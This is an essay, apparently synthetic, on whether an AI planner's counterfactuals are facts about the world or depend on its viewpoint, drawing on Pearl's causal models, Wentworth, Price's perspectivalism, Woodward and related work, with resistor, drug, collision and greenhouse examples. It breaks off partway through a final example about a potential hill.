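# Are the counterfactuals an AI plans with facts about the world or features of its viewpoint?

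## What a planner's counterfactuals are

A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, under a supposition that may be false: "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The supposition can also turn out to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a doctor reasons that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he now shows, and concludes that Jones did take it. Anything that plans relies on counterfactuals. A chess program or a delivery robot compares what would happen if it took different actions, then takes only one of them. The outcomes it assigned to the rejected options never come about, so nobody can check them directly. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about whether the content of those outcomes comes from the world, from the planner's own position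 and abilities, or from choices its designers made.

A circuit with a single resistor is enough to raise the problem. The resistance is 1 kilohm (kΩ), the voltage across the resistor is 1 volt, and the current through it is 1 milliamp (mA), in keeping with Ohm's law, V = IR. These readings are the same whether the circuit runs on a voltage supply, which holds the voltage steady, or a current supply, which holds the current steady. If someone then replaces the resistor with a 2 kΩ one, the current falls to 0.5 mA on the voltage supply, but on the current supply the voltage rises to 2 V.

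Suppose a planner wants to keep the resistor cool and can either leave the old one in place or swap it. The heat the resistor gives off, in milliwatts (mW), is voltage times current.

| Option | On a voltage supply | On a current supply |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the 1 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 1 mA, 1 mW | 1 V, 1 mA, 1 mW |
| Swap in 2 kΩ | 1 V, 0.5 mA, 0.5 mW | 2 V, 1 mA, 2 mW |

The swap halves the heat in one circuit and doubles it in the other. A planner with the wrong model of the supply will pick the wrong action, even if it has the right goal and a perfect record of past readings.

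### Graphs, conditioning and intervention

Ohm's law cannot distinguish the two circuits, because it holds in both. It also has no direction, since any two of the quantities give the third. Woodward (2022) discusses an older form of the same puzzle, the flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate either the pole's height or the shadow's length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way around.

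A causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from cause to effect, supplies the direction. For the voltage supply, arrows run from the supply's knob to the voltage, and from the voltage and the resistance to the current. For the current supply, arrows run from the knob to the current, and from the current and the resistance to the voltage. To get numbers from the graph, a modeller gives each variable a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a background term for whatever the model leaves out. The graph and its mechanisms together make up a structural causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed.

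An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows Pearl in treating this as surgery on the model. The operation do(X = x) replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism alone. The other variables are then recomputed from the modified model. Under do(R = 2 kΩ), the knob on the voltage supply still sets the voltage, and the current is recomputed as V/R. The knob on the current supply still sets the current, and the voltage is recomputed as IR. These two calculations give the bottom row of the table.

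Conditioning, written P(Y | X = x), is a different operation. It updates on X = x as evidence and leaves every mechanism unchanged. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with two dice in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference, which is zero with probability 1/6. If you learn that the sum is 2, you can infer that both dice show one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. But suppose the person announcing the sum says "two" whatever the dice show. This is do(X = 2), and P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6 because the announcement doesn't affect the dice.

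### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association (what does seeing X indicate about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if someone does X?) and counterfactual (what would Y have been, given what actually happened, if X had been different?). Bareinboim and colleagues apply all three to one invented medical case.

A quarter of the patients in the example have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant patients show the symptom of high blood pressure, and 95% of them have it. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with the symptom and to 10% of those without it.

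The drug looks excellent at the level of association, since 74% of the patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. But it looks bad at the level of intervention, since 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everybody and 40% would survive if nobody got it. The drug looks better in the records than it is because doctors mostly gave it to people who had good prospects anyway.

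The third level concerns whether the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in a primer for the Causal Incentives Working Group, break such a question into abduction, intervention and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to update the background facts: of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% were resistant. Intervention gives them all the drug in the model. Prediction then finds that the resistant ones survive, so about 2% would have lived. No experiment could measure that number directly, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have already died.

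Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave some questions at the higher levels unanswered. *TRACE* (2026), a schema for auditing what AI agents commit themselves to, turns this into a working rule. Under the rule, association can support prediction and screening but "cannot by itself authorize an intervention".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the line between the upper two levels is blurred, because the definition of an intervention already refers to what would happen if something were different. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) defends a version of the line on practical grounds. Calculating the probability of a typical counterfactual requires the full mechanisms, whereas the probabilities of the simpler ones at the level of intervention can be calculated from observational data and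 the causal graph alone. This holds when the graph leaves out no common causes, but may fail otherwise. Maudlin seems right about the vocabulary, since a planner's forecast for an option it goes on to reject is a counterfactual in the ordinary philosophical sense, even though Pearl would place it at the level of intervention.

### How a planner ranks its options

A modeller turns a causal graph into a planning problem by adding two kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the planner can choose, and a utility node stands for what it is trying to get. Everitt and colleagues call the result a causal influence diagram. The arrows into a decision node show what the planner can observe before it acts. The decision node starts without a mechanism. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes decisions as "made exogenously to the model". The planner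 supplies the missing mechanism with a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

To rank the policies, the planner inserts each candidate policy π in turn as the mechanism of the decision node, changing nothing else. This completes the model, so the planner can compute the expected total of the utility nodes, E_π[U]. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected total.

In the medical example, suppose the planner decides who gets the drug, its utility is survival, and it can see whether a patient has the symptom. Treating everybody gives a survival rate of 25%, and treating nobody gives 40%. The best available policy is to treat only the patients with the symptom, which gives 47%, because all of those patients are resistant and the drug saves them, while the others keep the chances they have without it. A planner that ignored the symptom and ranked the two actions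 by conditioning would compare 74% for treating with 32% for not treating. It would then treat everybody, which is the worst of the three policies.

Besides the arrows, the calculation requires someone or something to settle which variables the model contains, which of them an action may change, what stays fixed meanwhile, and how the rest responds. Those four things make up the planner's counterfactual structure, which also includes leaving the decision node without a mechanism. The planner therefore treats its own choice as having no causes inside the model, and hence as no evidence about anything upstream. This is harmless for a resistor swap, but much less obviously so when other parts of the world contain predictions or copies of the planner.

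### Wentworth's division between map and territory

In *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, the researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2019) used the resistor to argue that this structure belongs partly to the model (the "map") and partly to the thing modelled (the "territory").

On his account, the answer to each what-if is a physical fact that somebody can check by swapping the resistor and reading the meters. The puzzle about whether voltage causes current or current causes voltage arises from looking at the resistor alone. The supply also strongly affects how the circuit responds, so it belongs in the territory too. But which what-ifs a model should support is "mainly a property of the map". Someone might want to know the mass of the components, or the number of protons in a wire modulo 3, and a circuit diagram is no help with either.

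Wentworth does not think the choice is arbitrary. He thinks some classes of question are "natural", meaning that a little information is enough to answer all of them. For example, the resistance and the supply's setting are enough to predict every voltage and current after any number of swaps and turns of the knob. He also looked for another class of questions about a circuit on a voltage supply that could be answered correctly using the current-to-voltage model. All he could find was "swap the voltage supply for a current supply, and then...", which only confirms that each model fits its own supply.

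Commenters pointed out that real current supplies are often voltage supplies with a feedback controller inside, so the arrow from current to voltage might be a fiction. Wentworth replied that temperature and burner also affect each other in a loop inside a thermostat system, but for the person at the dial, turning it changes the room's temperature. A model with that arrow is correct in some sense that a model with the arrow reversed is not. Another commenter gave an example without a controller. Some pumps deliver a nearly constant flow and others a nearly constant pressure because of how they work, and a throttle in the pipe acts as the resistor.

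Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more serious objection in a comment on the post. The claim that we can swap the resistor depends on the word "can", and unless someone actually swaps it, he wrote, "you are grounding counterfactuals in more counterfactuals." Wentworth conceded the point and moved counterfactuals into the map, but he denied that this makes them anywhere near as subjective as it sounds. He argued that, for a wide variety of goals, a map has to match the territory to be useful, and that this constrains counterfactuals tightly, just as it constrains probabilities.

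That reply is good when similar options are sometimes tried. A planner that mistakes current supplies for voltage supplies will sooner or later swap a resistor and get four times the heat it predicted. The reply is weaker for actions that nobody ever takes, because the world then constrains the model only through the assumption that untried cases resemble tried ones, and that assumption is also part of the modelling.

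Kokotajlo's objection has a long history. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which facts we hold fixed when we suppose that a dry, unlit match had been struck. We keep the oxygen and the dryness, but we cannot keep everything, since one of the facts is that the match did not light. Defining the facts we keep as those that would still have been true if someone had struck the match is circular, because that definition uses another counterfactual. With a causal graph, we can follow a definite procedure. We cut the arrows into the variable we are supposing to be different, recompute whatever lies downstream, and keep the rest. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute whether one can understand the model's equations without already understanding counterfactuals.

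The resistor example also has a Goodman problem. If someone puts a 2 kΩ resistor in the current-supply circuit and turns the knob down so that the voltage stays at 1 V, the current is 0.5 mA, just as it would be with the voltage supply. So if "swap the resistor while keeping the voltage at 1 V" counts as a single action, the two circuits respond to it in the same way. One commenter took this as a sign that what counts as a basic action depends on the agent. Wentworth objected that keeping the voltage constant that way takes either a remarkable coincidence or a control system, and that a control system is a real difference in the world. He called the idea speculative, but it fits the example, because a person or machine that watches the voltmeter and adjusts the knob has in effect turned the current supply into a voltage supply.

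Another commenter, Shmi, wanted to drop counterfactuals and ask only what will happen if you do X in a similar set-up. That works nearly as well for repeatable experiments, but a planner still has to assign outcomes to the options it will reject. In Wentworth's example, parents decide to pay a ransom because of what they believe would happen if they didn't.

### Objective, learnable, or up to the designer

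Much of this argument conflates three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether counterfactuals are objective, meaning that their truth does not depend on who is asking. The second is whether a planner can learn them from the data it can get, and the third is whether a designer has to choose them.

"Objective" needs some care, because a concept can depend on the people who use it in several ways, which Ismael (2015) distinguishes in *How do causes depend on us?* "Nearby" contains a hidden parameter, the speaker's location, so a place can be nearby for one person and far away for another. Other concepts depend on their users only pragmatically. A physical description that leaves people out is enough to determine whether a claim is true, but many other descriptions would have been just as good physically, and facts about people explain why they care about this one. Wentworth's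 position seems to involve pragmatic dependence. Ismael proposes the same reading for perspectivalism, the view that what counts as cause and effect depends partly on the situation of a deliberating agent.

A planner can learn counterfactuals whose truth depends on its viewpoint. Suppose two robot arms are bolted to opposite ends of a workbench, with a cup within reach of only one. "If I reached for the cup, I would touch it" is true for that arm and false for the other. Each arm can find out its own answer by reaching, so nobody has to program it in.

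A planner may be unable to learn the answer even when it is an objective fact. Whether the resistor is on a voltage supply or a current supply is a physical fact, but a steady reading of 1 V and 1 mA is consistent with both. Turning an unlabelled knob does not help, since voltage and current rise and fall together in both circuits. The effect of swapping the resistor is therefore not identifiable from the meter readings, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely. It becomes identifiable once the planner can change resistors, because a single swap shows which supply is connected. So what a planner can learn depends on its abilities, even when the fact in question does not. Exactly which facts about cause and effect an agent must learn to act well can be settled by proof, and some of these proofs exist.

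In some cases, a question remains open even when every physical fact is known. Suppose the planner has swapped in the 2 kΩ resistor on the current supply, and its designer wants to penalise it for the heat it caused. The planner caused 1 mW compared with leaving the old resistor in, and 2 mW compared with switching the supply off. Both figures are correct, and the designer has to choose which comparison matters because no further measurement of the circuit can settle it.

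Variables raise a similar difficulty. One commenter on the primer by Hammond and colleagues held that once we have the variables, and a way to "set" and "get" each of them, causality is "an objective property of the universe". Another replied that the variables are already a frame of reference, and imagined a sprinkler wired to run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to him. The sensor does not detect violet, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The two commenters ended up nearly agreeing that causality is relative to a frame, that the variables define the frame, and that the owner and the sensor were measuring different variables. The first commenter added, fairly, that every language has this problem of reference.

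Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* looks at how causal inference gets harder when one describes the same system with a different but equivalent set of variables. The resistor is a small example. If we describe the circuit by its heat instead of its current, the instruction "set the heat to 2 mW" is ambiguous, because more than one intervention would carry it out. Turning up the knob with the old resistor in place gives about 1.4 V and 1.4 mA, while putting a 2 kΩ resistor on the current supply gives 2 V and 1 mA.

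A designer doesn't have to settle all of this by hand, because a planner could try to learn from people's instructions and corrections which comparison they have in mind when they complain about wasted heat. But this evidence is about people, so a planner that had studied only circuits would have none of it.

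## Agents that deliberate backwards in time, and whether causation depends on viewpoint

The arrows in a causal graph nearly always run from earlier events to later ones. For example, somebody turns a knob, and then the voltage rises. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, call this one of the most striking features of causation and ask why it holds. Huw Price thinks part of the explanation is that we remember the past and make choices about the future. If he is right, some of the structure of a planner's counterfactuals comes from its position in time, and a planner in a very different position could have counterfactuals with a different structure without making a mistake.

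The idea is older than Price. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that the general difference between cause and effect seems to arise from the situation we are in when we deliberate (quoted in Eagle 2023, *Causal Fictionalism*).

### Causes as means to an end

Price and Peter Menzies developed the idea in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), which proposes an agency theory: we understand causes as means by which an agent could bring about effects. Price had already published a definition of causation in 1991, and Popa's *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* (2016) reproduces it. On this definition, event A causes a distinct event B if and only if ensuring A, rather than its absence, would be an effective strategy for a free agent who wanted B above everything else.

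On this definition, striking a match causes a flame because someone who badly wanted a flame would do well to strike a match. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, because pushing the needle down wouldn't help someone who badly wanted a storm. The decision has to be free because, although the needle usually moves with the weather, a free decision to push it has no connection with the air pressure, so the correlation disappears.

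Menzies and Price compared causation with colour. On one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Philosophers call such a property a secondary quality because it consists in a relation to human responses. Menzies and Price held that our concept of causation relates to our experience as agents in the way our concept of red relates to our experience as observers. *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price 2014) explains that "experience" here has the sense it has in a job advertisement, where "teaching experience" means having taught rather than having watched others teach.

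The definition looks circular, since bringing something about is already a way of causing it. Menzies and Price answered that people learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, just as children learn "red" from samples without a theory of colour. Price later preferred to drop the definition and try to explain why creatures like us think and talk in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. This explanation requires people to be agents but not to think of themselves as agents, so the theorist can describe what they do in causal language without circularity. This works, but it leaves open what causation is.

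Critics also said that the theory is too human-centred, because it seems to imply that nothing caused anything before there were people. Menzies and Price replied that sunsets were red before anyone had eyes. We apply our actual standard of colour when we ask about an ancient sunset, and we can apply our actual standard of causation when we ask what an ancient volcano caused. They also doubted that agents with different powers would disagree about causes. They thought the only relevant exception was a creature that could not act at all, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined, which would lack the concept of causation. Price later came to think that this was not the only exception.

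The theory has more trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the movement of continental plates, which causes earthquakes. Menzies and Price said that we extend the concept of causation by analogy, from situations we can manipulate to situations with similar intrinsic, non-causal features. James Woodward, the philosopher behind the main rival theory, objected that small models of large natural processes often mislead, because a process that hardly matters at the scale of the model can matter a great deal at the scale of a continent. A good model has to share the causal processes of the thing it represents, so the similarity between them is causal.

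Price replies that Woodward has the same difficulty. Everyone believes there is causation inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so everyone needs some principle for extending the concept to such places. This seems right as a defence of Price's later view, but it doesn't save the 1993 theory, because Menzies and Price were trying to define causation in non-causal terms, which Woodward never attempted.

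### Price's argument for perspectivalism

Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, argues that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent in a way that their users don't normally notice. The argument has five premises:

1. The basic laws of physics are almost symmetric in time. They constrain what came before a given state as much as they constrain what comes after it.
2. A deliberating agent treats some matters as open to its choice and everything else as fixed. Whatever it knows, or could find out before choosing, has to be among the fixed matters.
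3. We can find out much more about the past than about the future before we choose. This is because of the thermodynamic gradient in our part of the universe: entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, was very low in the past and has risen since. The basic laws do not require it.
4. In a region where the gradient ran the other way, intelligent creatures would remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. They would therefore apply "cause" to the event we call the effect.
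5. Their way of applying the word would be as correct as ours.

Price concludes that the direction of causation is a matter of perspective. He claims only that physics allows agents that deliberate backwards in time, not that they exist, and he thinks the possibility is enough to support his conclusion.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise. Price divides an agent's options into those it controls immediately, such as pressing a switch, and those it can achieve indirectly, such as lighting the room. Everything else is a fixture. If you are deciding whether to take the train, you can't treat "I will take the train" as information you already have, because then there would be nothing left to decide. In Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". The premise isn't stated in terms of past or future, so it applies just as well to a creature that knows about what comes after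 its choices rather than before.

His favourite comparison is with foreigners. People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner", but each group applies the word to the other. Foreigners are real, and there are facts to discover about them. But someone who had never travelled might think that foreignness was a property some people simply have, and would learn otherwise on finding out that those people use the word too.

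### One collision, described twice

Suppose a 2 kg ball rolls to the right at 3 metres per second (m/s) and hits a 1 kg ball that is standing still. If the collision conserves kinetic energy, both balls then move to the right, the heavy one at 1 m/s and the light one at 4 m/s. Anyone who knows the two speeds before the collision can use conservation of momentum and energy to calculate the two speeds after it, and anyone who knows the speeds after it can calculate the speeds before.

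We would say that the heavy ball made the light ball move. The reversed creature remembers what we call the end of the episode. It sees the light ball, moving at 4 m/s, run into the back of the heavy ball, moving at 1 m/s. The light ball stops and the heavy ball speeds up to 3 m/s, so the creature would say that the light ball made the heavy ball speed up.

The two descriptions agree about every speed either ball ever had, but they disagree about counterfactuals. In the table, "before" and "after" mean what they mean to us, and somebody outside the system sets the speed named in the first column.

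| Supposition | What we would say | What the reversed creature would say |
|---|---|---|
| The heavy ball moves right at 6 m/s before the collision | After it, the heavy ball would move at 2 m/s and the light ball at 8 m/s | After it, the balls would still move at 1 m/s and 4 m/s |
| The light ball moves right at 7 m/s after the collision | Before it, the heavy ball would still have moved at 3 m/s and the light ball would still have been at rest | Before it, the heavy ball would have moved right at 5 m/s and the light ball left at 1 m/s |

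In the second row, we imagine somebody giving the light ball an extra push as it leaves, which changes nothing earlier. The creature holds the heavy ball's speed fixed at 1 m/s, because it remembers that speed, and works out what the speeds before the collision must have been. Both answers use the same mechanics correctly. They differ only because we treat the speeds before the collision as inputs, while the creature treats the speeds after it as inputs.

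### Woodward's answer and Price's rejoinder

Woodward's theory, interventionism, keeps the link between causing and manipulating but removes the agent from the definition. As Popa explains it, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every other variable in the set stayed the same. An intervention must cut X off from its usual causes and affect Y only through X. Neither definition refers to people, and a coin toss that decides who gets a medicine is closer to an intervention than a doctor's considered decision is.

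This deals with a case that a simple agency theory gets wrong. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect, and they recover because the attention does them good. The experimenter acted freely, and the patients who took the drug did better, but the drug didn't cause the recovery. Giving the drug affected the patients' health through the attention that came with it, so it was not an intervention on the drug alone. A planner could make the same mistake about its own actions if it assumed that every free action is an intervention on the variable it has in mind.

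Woodward agrees that we have a concept of causation because there are things we can manipulate. But he thinks that concept includes the idea that causal relations would still hold if we couldn't manipulate anything, or didn't exist. Otherwise, he argues, our abilities and interests would create the connections between means and ends, which would take god-like powers. He also asks why evolution would have given animals a distinction between causes and correlations if there were only correlations.

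Price accepts most of this. He never claimed that wanting something creates a causal connection, any more than drawing a border creates the people on the other side of it. On evolution, he compares causation to words like "here" and "now". No map of the world contains a "here", but a creature needs to know where it is on the map to find its way. Causation could be useful in the same way and still depend on its users' situation.

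Price's main reply is that nobody can eliminate the "we" from Woodward's phrase "situations in which we could manipulate". *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020), which develops a physical model of a causal agent, quotes his claim that the notion of intervention is "ineliminably perspectival". Agents who knew different things before they acted would count different things as open to manipulation, and Price sees no neutral position from which we are right and they are wrong.

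He also gives an everyday example, in which a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have lived if a stranger from a distant city had brought some, but we don't blame the stranger, because we don't treat the visit as a serious possibility. Woodward admits that such judgements bring a small subjective element into our causal claims. In Price's terms, we treat the stranger's behaviour as a fixture, but somebody else might treat it as an option.

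The example is weaker than Price suggests. Two people can disagree about whether the stranger's absence deserves a mention and still agree that a visit with antibiotics would have saved the patient. They differ over which variables to include, and once they include the same ones they get the same counterfactuals. Popa thinks this is enough to rule out complete independence from agents, because somebody has to choose the variables. Popa also reports Woodward's reply that once we specify our goals in enough detail, the right choice of variables is objective.

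In Price's other example, a distant region connects with ours only through two wormholes, which are tunnels through space and time. We send one clock through each, and the clocks come out running in opposite directions in time. What we could bring about in that region would then depend on which wormhole we used, and we have no way to tell which clock is right. Price thinks this leaves the objectivist with a dilemma. Either we extend our concept of causation to the region by our own standards and get two answers, or causation there has a true direction that nobody could ever discover.

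A third option is to say that the concept of causation doesn't apply in the wormhole cases. *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* (Weinberger, Williams and Woodward 2026) argues that our causal concepts and strategies exploit an infrastructure in the actual world, and that we shouldn't expect them to be reliable where it is missing. On this view, the wormholes show that causal reasoning has limits, but this doesn't imply that it depends on a viewpoint wherever it works.

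### Three ways of depending on us

Ismael thinks that Price and Woodward are each right about something, and that their dispute persists because "depends on us" can mean three things. A term can be an indexical like "here" or "now", which signals that its reference shifts with the speaker. It can also have a hidden parameter, as "nearby" does, or depend on us only pragmatically. Price's comparison with foreigners suggests a hidden parameter, but Ismael argues that Price's thought experiment supports only pragmatic dependence.

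Hilary Putnam imagined a world where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. Most philosophers say that XYZ isn't water, whatever the inhabitants call it, rather than that "water" has a hidden parameter. We could likewise say that whatever plays the role of causation in the reversed creatures' planning isn't causation. The creatures' existence wouldn't show whether this description is better than saying that causation depends on viewpoint.

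Ismael tried the example on students and on friends outside philosophy, and opinions were divided every time. She takes this to mean that ordinary usage has no rule for such cases. People can use "cause" correctly all their lives without knowing what to make of a headline announcing creatures for whom effects come before causes, whereas using "foreigner" correctly requires knowing that the people it refers to change when you cross a border.

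She prefers a comparison with simultaneity in relativity theory. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, and they did not learn this by analysing the word "simultaneous". For cause and effect, the frame is the choice of which variables to treat as exogenous, with values set outside the model. The two columns of the collision table differ in this choice. Pearl wrote that such a choice "creates asymmetry in the way we look at things". *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021) treats this remark as a threat to the idea that causation is fundamental. On Ismael's account, the relations between the speeds are facts about the world, while the direction of causation comes from which variables we treat as exogenous.

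### DeWitt's objection, and a test of it

*Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (DeWitt 2026) argues that Price's positive argument rests on an unacceptable premise. Drawing on Woodward, DeWitt proposes instead that human concerns and practices identify which things are causes, while the causal relation itself is objective and independent of any agent's perspective.

That position conflicts most with the last premise in the list, that the reversed creature's use of "cause" would be as correct as ours. A realist of DeWitt's kind can accept that the laws are symmetric, that deliberators hold fixed what they can know, and even that the creatures are possible. The realist could still say that the creatures have picked out a different relation, or that they are wrong about ours. Without the last premise, the argument shows only that somebody could find it useful to reason in the other direction.

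*The fate of causal structure under time reversal* disputes another premise, Price's assumption that a universe with a reversed gradient would need no more fine-tuning than ours. It also denies that reversing the order of events in time would reverse their causal order. But even if we grant that Price's creatures could exist, the objection succeeds only if something other than our own habits favours one direction over the other.

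Ismael's *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* (2023) identifies the thermodynamic gradient as a candidate. Because entropy was so low in the past, once we know the present large-scale state of the world, what somebody does now tells us nothing more about what happened earlier, though it can tell us a lot about what will happen later.

Suppose that, in the two-ball example, a machine rolls a die as the heavy ball approaches and pushes the ball harder the higher the number. Over a thousand runs, the number will correlate with the balls' speeds after the collision but not with the heavy ball's speed before the push. The reversed creature could find the same pattern in the same records. The balls would seem to the creature to anticipate the die, and the push would seem to make no difference to anything the creature hoped to influence. To predict experiments in our region, it would do better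 to use our column of the table.

So the fifth premise looks false for events in a region like ours. The collision alone doesn't favour either direction, just as the resistor alone doesn't determine whether voltage drives current or current drives voltage. In both cases the surroundings determine it, and anybody can investigate them.

In the creature's own region, though, dice and pushes would show the opposite pattern, and its direction would be the right one. So a realist has to say either that causation runs away from the low-entropy end, whichever end that is, or that there is no causation in the creature's region. The first answer seems better to me only in the sense that it explains why the creature's plans succeed, and it gives up the idea that causation has one direction throughout the universe.

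That is a modest realism, close to Ismael's account of frames. DeWitt also concludes that Ismael's view is consistent with pragmatist realism.

Price doesn't think the gradient completes the explanation. In *The Practical Arrow*, he replies to Ismael that physics lets us predict the consequences of our actions, but that explaining why we can't affect the past also requires our own orientation in time as agents. He may well be right, but this doesn't restore the fifth premise, because the gradient also explains our orientation, and an agent with the wrong orientation for its surroundings would plan badly.

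### Control, evidence and useful fictions

A counterfactual can be good evidence but useless for control. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes argues that philosophers have mistakenly expected one relation to serve both purposes. In her example, your friend Clare meets you at a café as arranged. If she had not turned up, some mishap would probably have delayed her, and you would soon have received a text explaining why. You reach that conclusion by reasoning backwards from her absence to the mishap, then forwards to the text.

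Fernandes gives a method for such cases. We rewind to the branchpoint, the latest time at which the probabilities of Clare coming and not coming were both about as close to 0.5 as they ever get. We then take the probability of the text given her absence and the relevant facts up to that time, written P(C | A, Prior). These probabilities are objective chances, and the dynamics of the situation fix the branchpoint, so the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

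Suppose the mishap most likely to keep Clare away is a late train. Then "if Clare hadn't come, her train would probably have been late" is true in the evidential sense, but nobody could delay a train by keeping Clare out of a café. A planner that chose actions using evidential counterfactuals would make the same mistake as prescribing the drug because the patients who took it did well. The two roles diverge most famously in Newcomb's problem, where somebody has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice.

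Eagle doubts that physics contains causal relations of the kind a planner needs. The dynamical laws have no direction in time, and they don't connect one local event with another. They determine what happens at a single point only given the state of a whole slice through everything that could have influenced that point at or below the speed of light. A mosquito net reduces malaria, but only if nothing unusual interferes with it, and the laws alone give no reason to ignore such interference.

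We still need causal models to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. In Eagle's example, airstrips in wartime Melanesia were correlated with deliveries of goods, but building mock airstrips afterwards didn't bring more goods. He therefore explores fictionalism, the view that we can keep using causal models for their practical value without believing that they describe relations in the physical world. Fictionalism wouldn't change a planner's calculations. It matters more to someone who expects there to be a single correct model for the planner to find.

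### Two planners in one greenhouse

Suppose two planners look after a greenhouse. The heater warms the air inside to 8 degrees above the outdoor temperature if the vents are closed, and 2 degrees above it if they are open. One planner controls the heater and can read an outdoor thermometer, which shows 10 °C. The other controls the vents and can't see the thermometer, but thinks the outdoor temperature is equally likely to be 4 °C or 10 °C. The vents are open and the heater is off.

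The two planners disagree about how warm it would be inside if the heater came on. The heater planner leaves the vents as they are and answers 12 °C. The vent planner would close the vents whenever the heater came on, so it expects 15 °C, the average of 12 °C and 18 °C. If it could see the thermometer, it would answer 18 °C. Exchanging information therefore removes one source of disagreement, but the planners will still give different answers until they specify what happens to the vents.

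They can share counterfactuals only if each has a general enough idea of what it is doing. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent. An egocentric agent knows only what follows from its own actions. A second kind realises that the same relation holds when other agents act, and a third realises that it also holds when nobody acts. Price welcomes this distinction as an advance on his work with Menzies. An egocentric agent that controls a greenhouse heater might know that pressing its switch warms the greenhouse, but be unable to predict what would happen if the heater came on by itself.

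Interventionists, including a realist like DeWitt, hold that the planners must agree once they have specified an intervention completely. With the heater on, the vents closed and 10 °C outside, the correct answer is 18 °C for both planners. They may still differ in what they know, which variables they model and which possibilities they take seriously.

Price can accept all of that for these two planners. Both have records of yesterday but not of tomorrow, so they will agree about the direction of causation. But he allows more disagreement about what caused what without either planner being at fault. If the plants freeze, the heater planner may treat the open vents as part of the background and blame the idle heater, while the vent planner blames the vents. Popa expects less variation because she thinks deliberation has the same structure for all agents, and that this structure keeps the truth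 of causal claims from varying arbitrarily with their abilities. Ismael thinks the planners can translate between their models by stating which variables each treats as inputs.

On Fernandes's view, the planners should also share some evidential counterfactuals. If the vents usually close on cold days, both can accept that closed vents would have meant a colder morning, though the vent planner can't make the morning colder by closing them. Eagle's fictionalism would let the planners keep different causal models if each model picked out strategies that worked. They would still have to agree about the thermometer readings, including the reading after somebody had closed the vents and switched on the heater.

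## A machine that learns causes from its own sensors and actuators

Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel, of the University of Queensland, try to say what a causal viewpoint physically consists of, whereas Price describes only how his imaginary creatures would reason. The "causal agent" in their *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* is a machine that somebody could build. It is an open system, meaning that it exchanges energy with its surroundings, and a source of low-entropy energy keeps it out of equilibrium with them. It has sensors, which the world acts on, and actuators, which it uses to change the world. A memory records what both have done, and a learning component finds correlations between the two records.

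A machine would need more than sensors to learn causes. The light and temperature readings on a Mars rover would rise and fall together every day, but changing one reading would not change the other. A machine with actuators can start by firing them at random and recording the results of these interventions.

### Work in and work out

Sensors and actuators differ in the direction in which work is done. In Milburn and Shrapnel's simplest model, each device has a low-energy state and a high-energy state. A sensor stays in the low state until something outside does work on it and raises it to the high state. An actuator starts in the high state and does work on the world as it drops to the low one.

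Random disturbances make both devices jump between a low and a high state while they are idle. If γ₁ is the rate of jumps up and γ₀ the rate of jumps down, the ratio of time in the high state to time in the low state is γ₁/γ₀. In one simulation this ratio is 0.1 for the sensor and 10 for the actuator, so the sensor is wrongly high about 9% of the time and the actuator is wrongly low equally often. Supplying power can reduce this error but never remove it, because an error-free device would have zero entropy.

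This account of sensing and acting has a direction in time, even though it doesn't mention people or free choice. Running the model backwards swaps the two rates, which turns sensors into actuators and vice versa. As Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) argue in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, the machine can act only towards the thermodynamic future and learn only about the thermodynamic past, so the arrows in its model run from its actuators to its sensors. Machines in regions with opposite gradients would disagree about the direction of causation, and Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel take this to support perspectivalism. But as with Price's creatures, the disagreement fits a modest realism at least as well.

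### The potential hill

Suppose the machine fires particles along a frictionless track towards a small hill. Half of them have 1 unit of energy and half have 3, and it takes 2 units to get over the hill. The low-energy particles roll back to the machine. The high-energy ones cross the hill and hit an absorber on the far side, which warms up.

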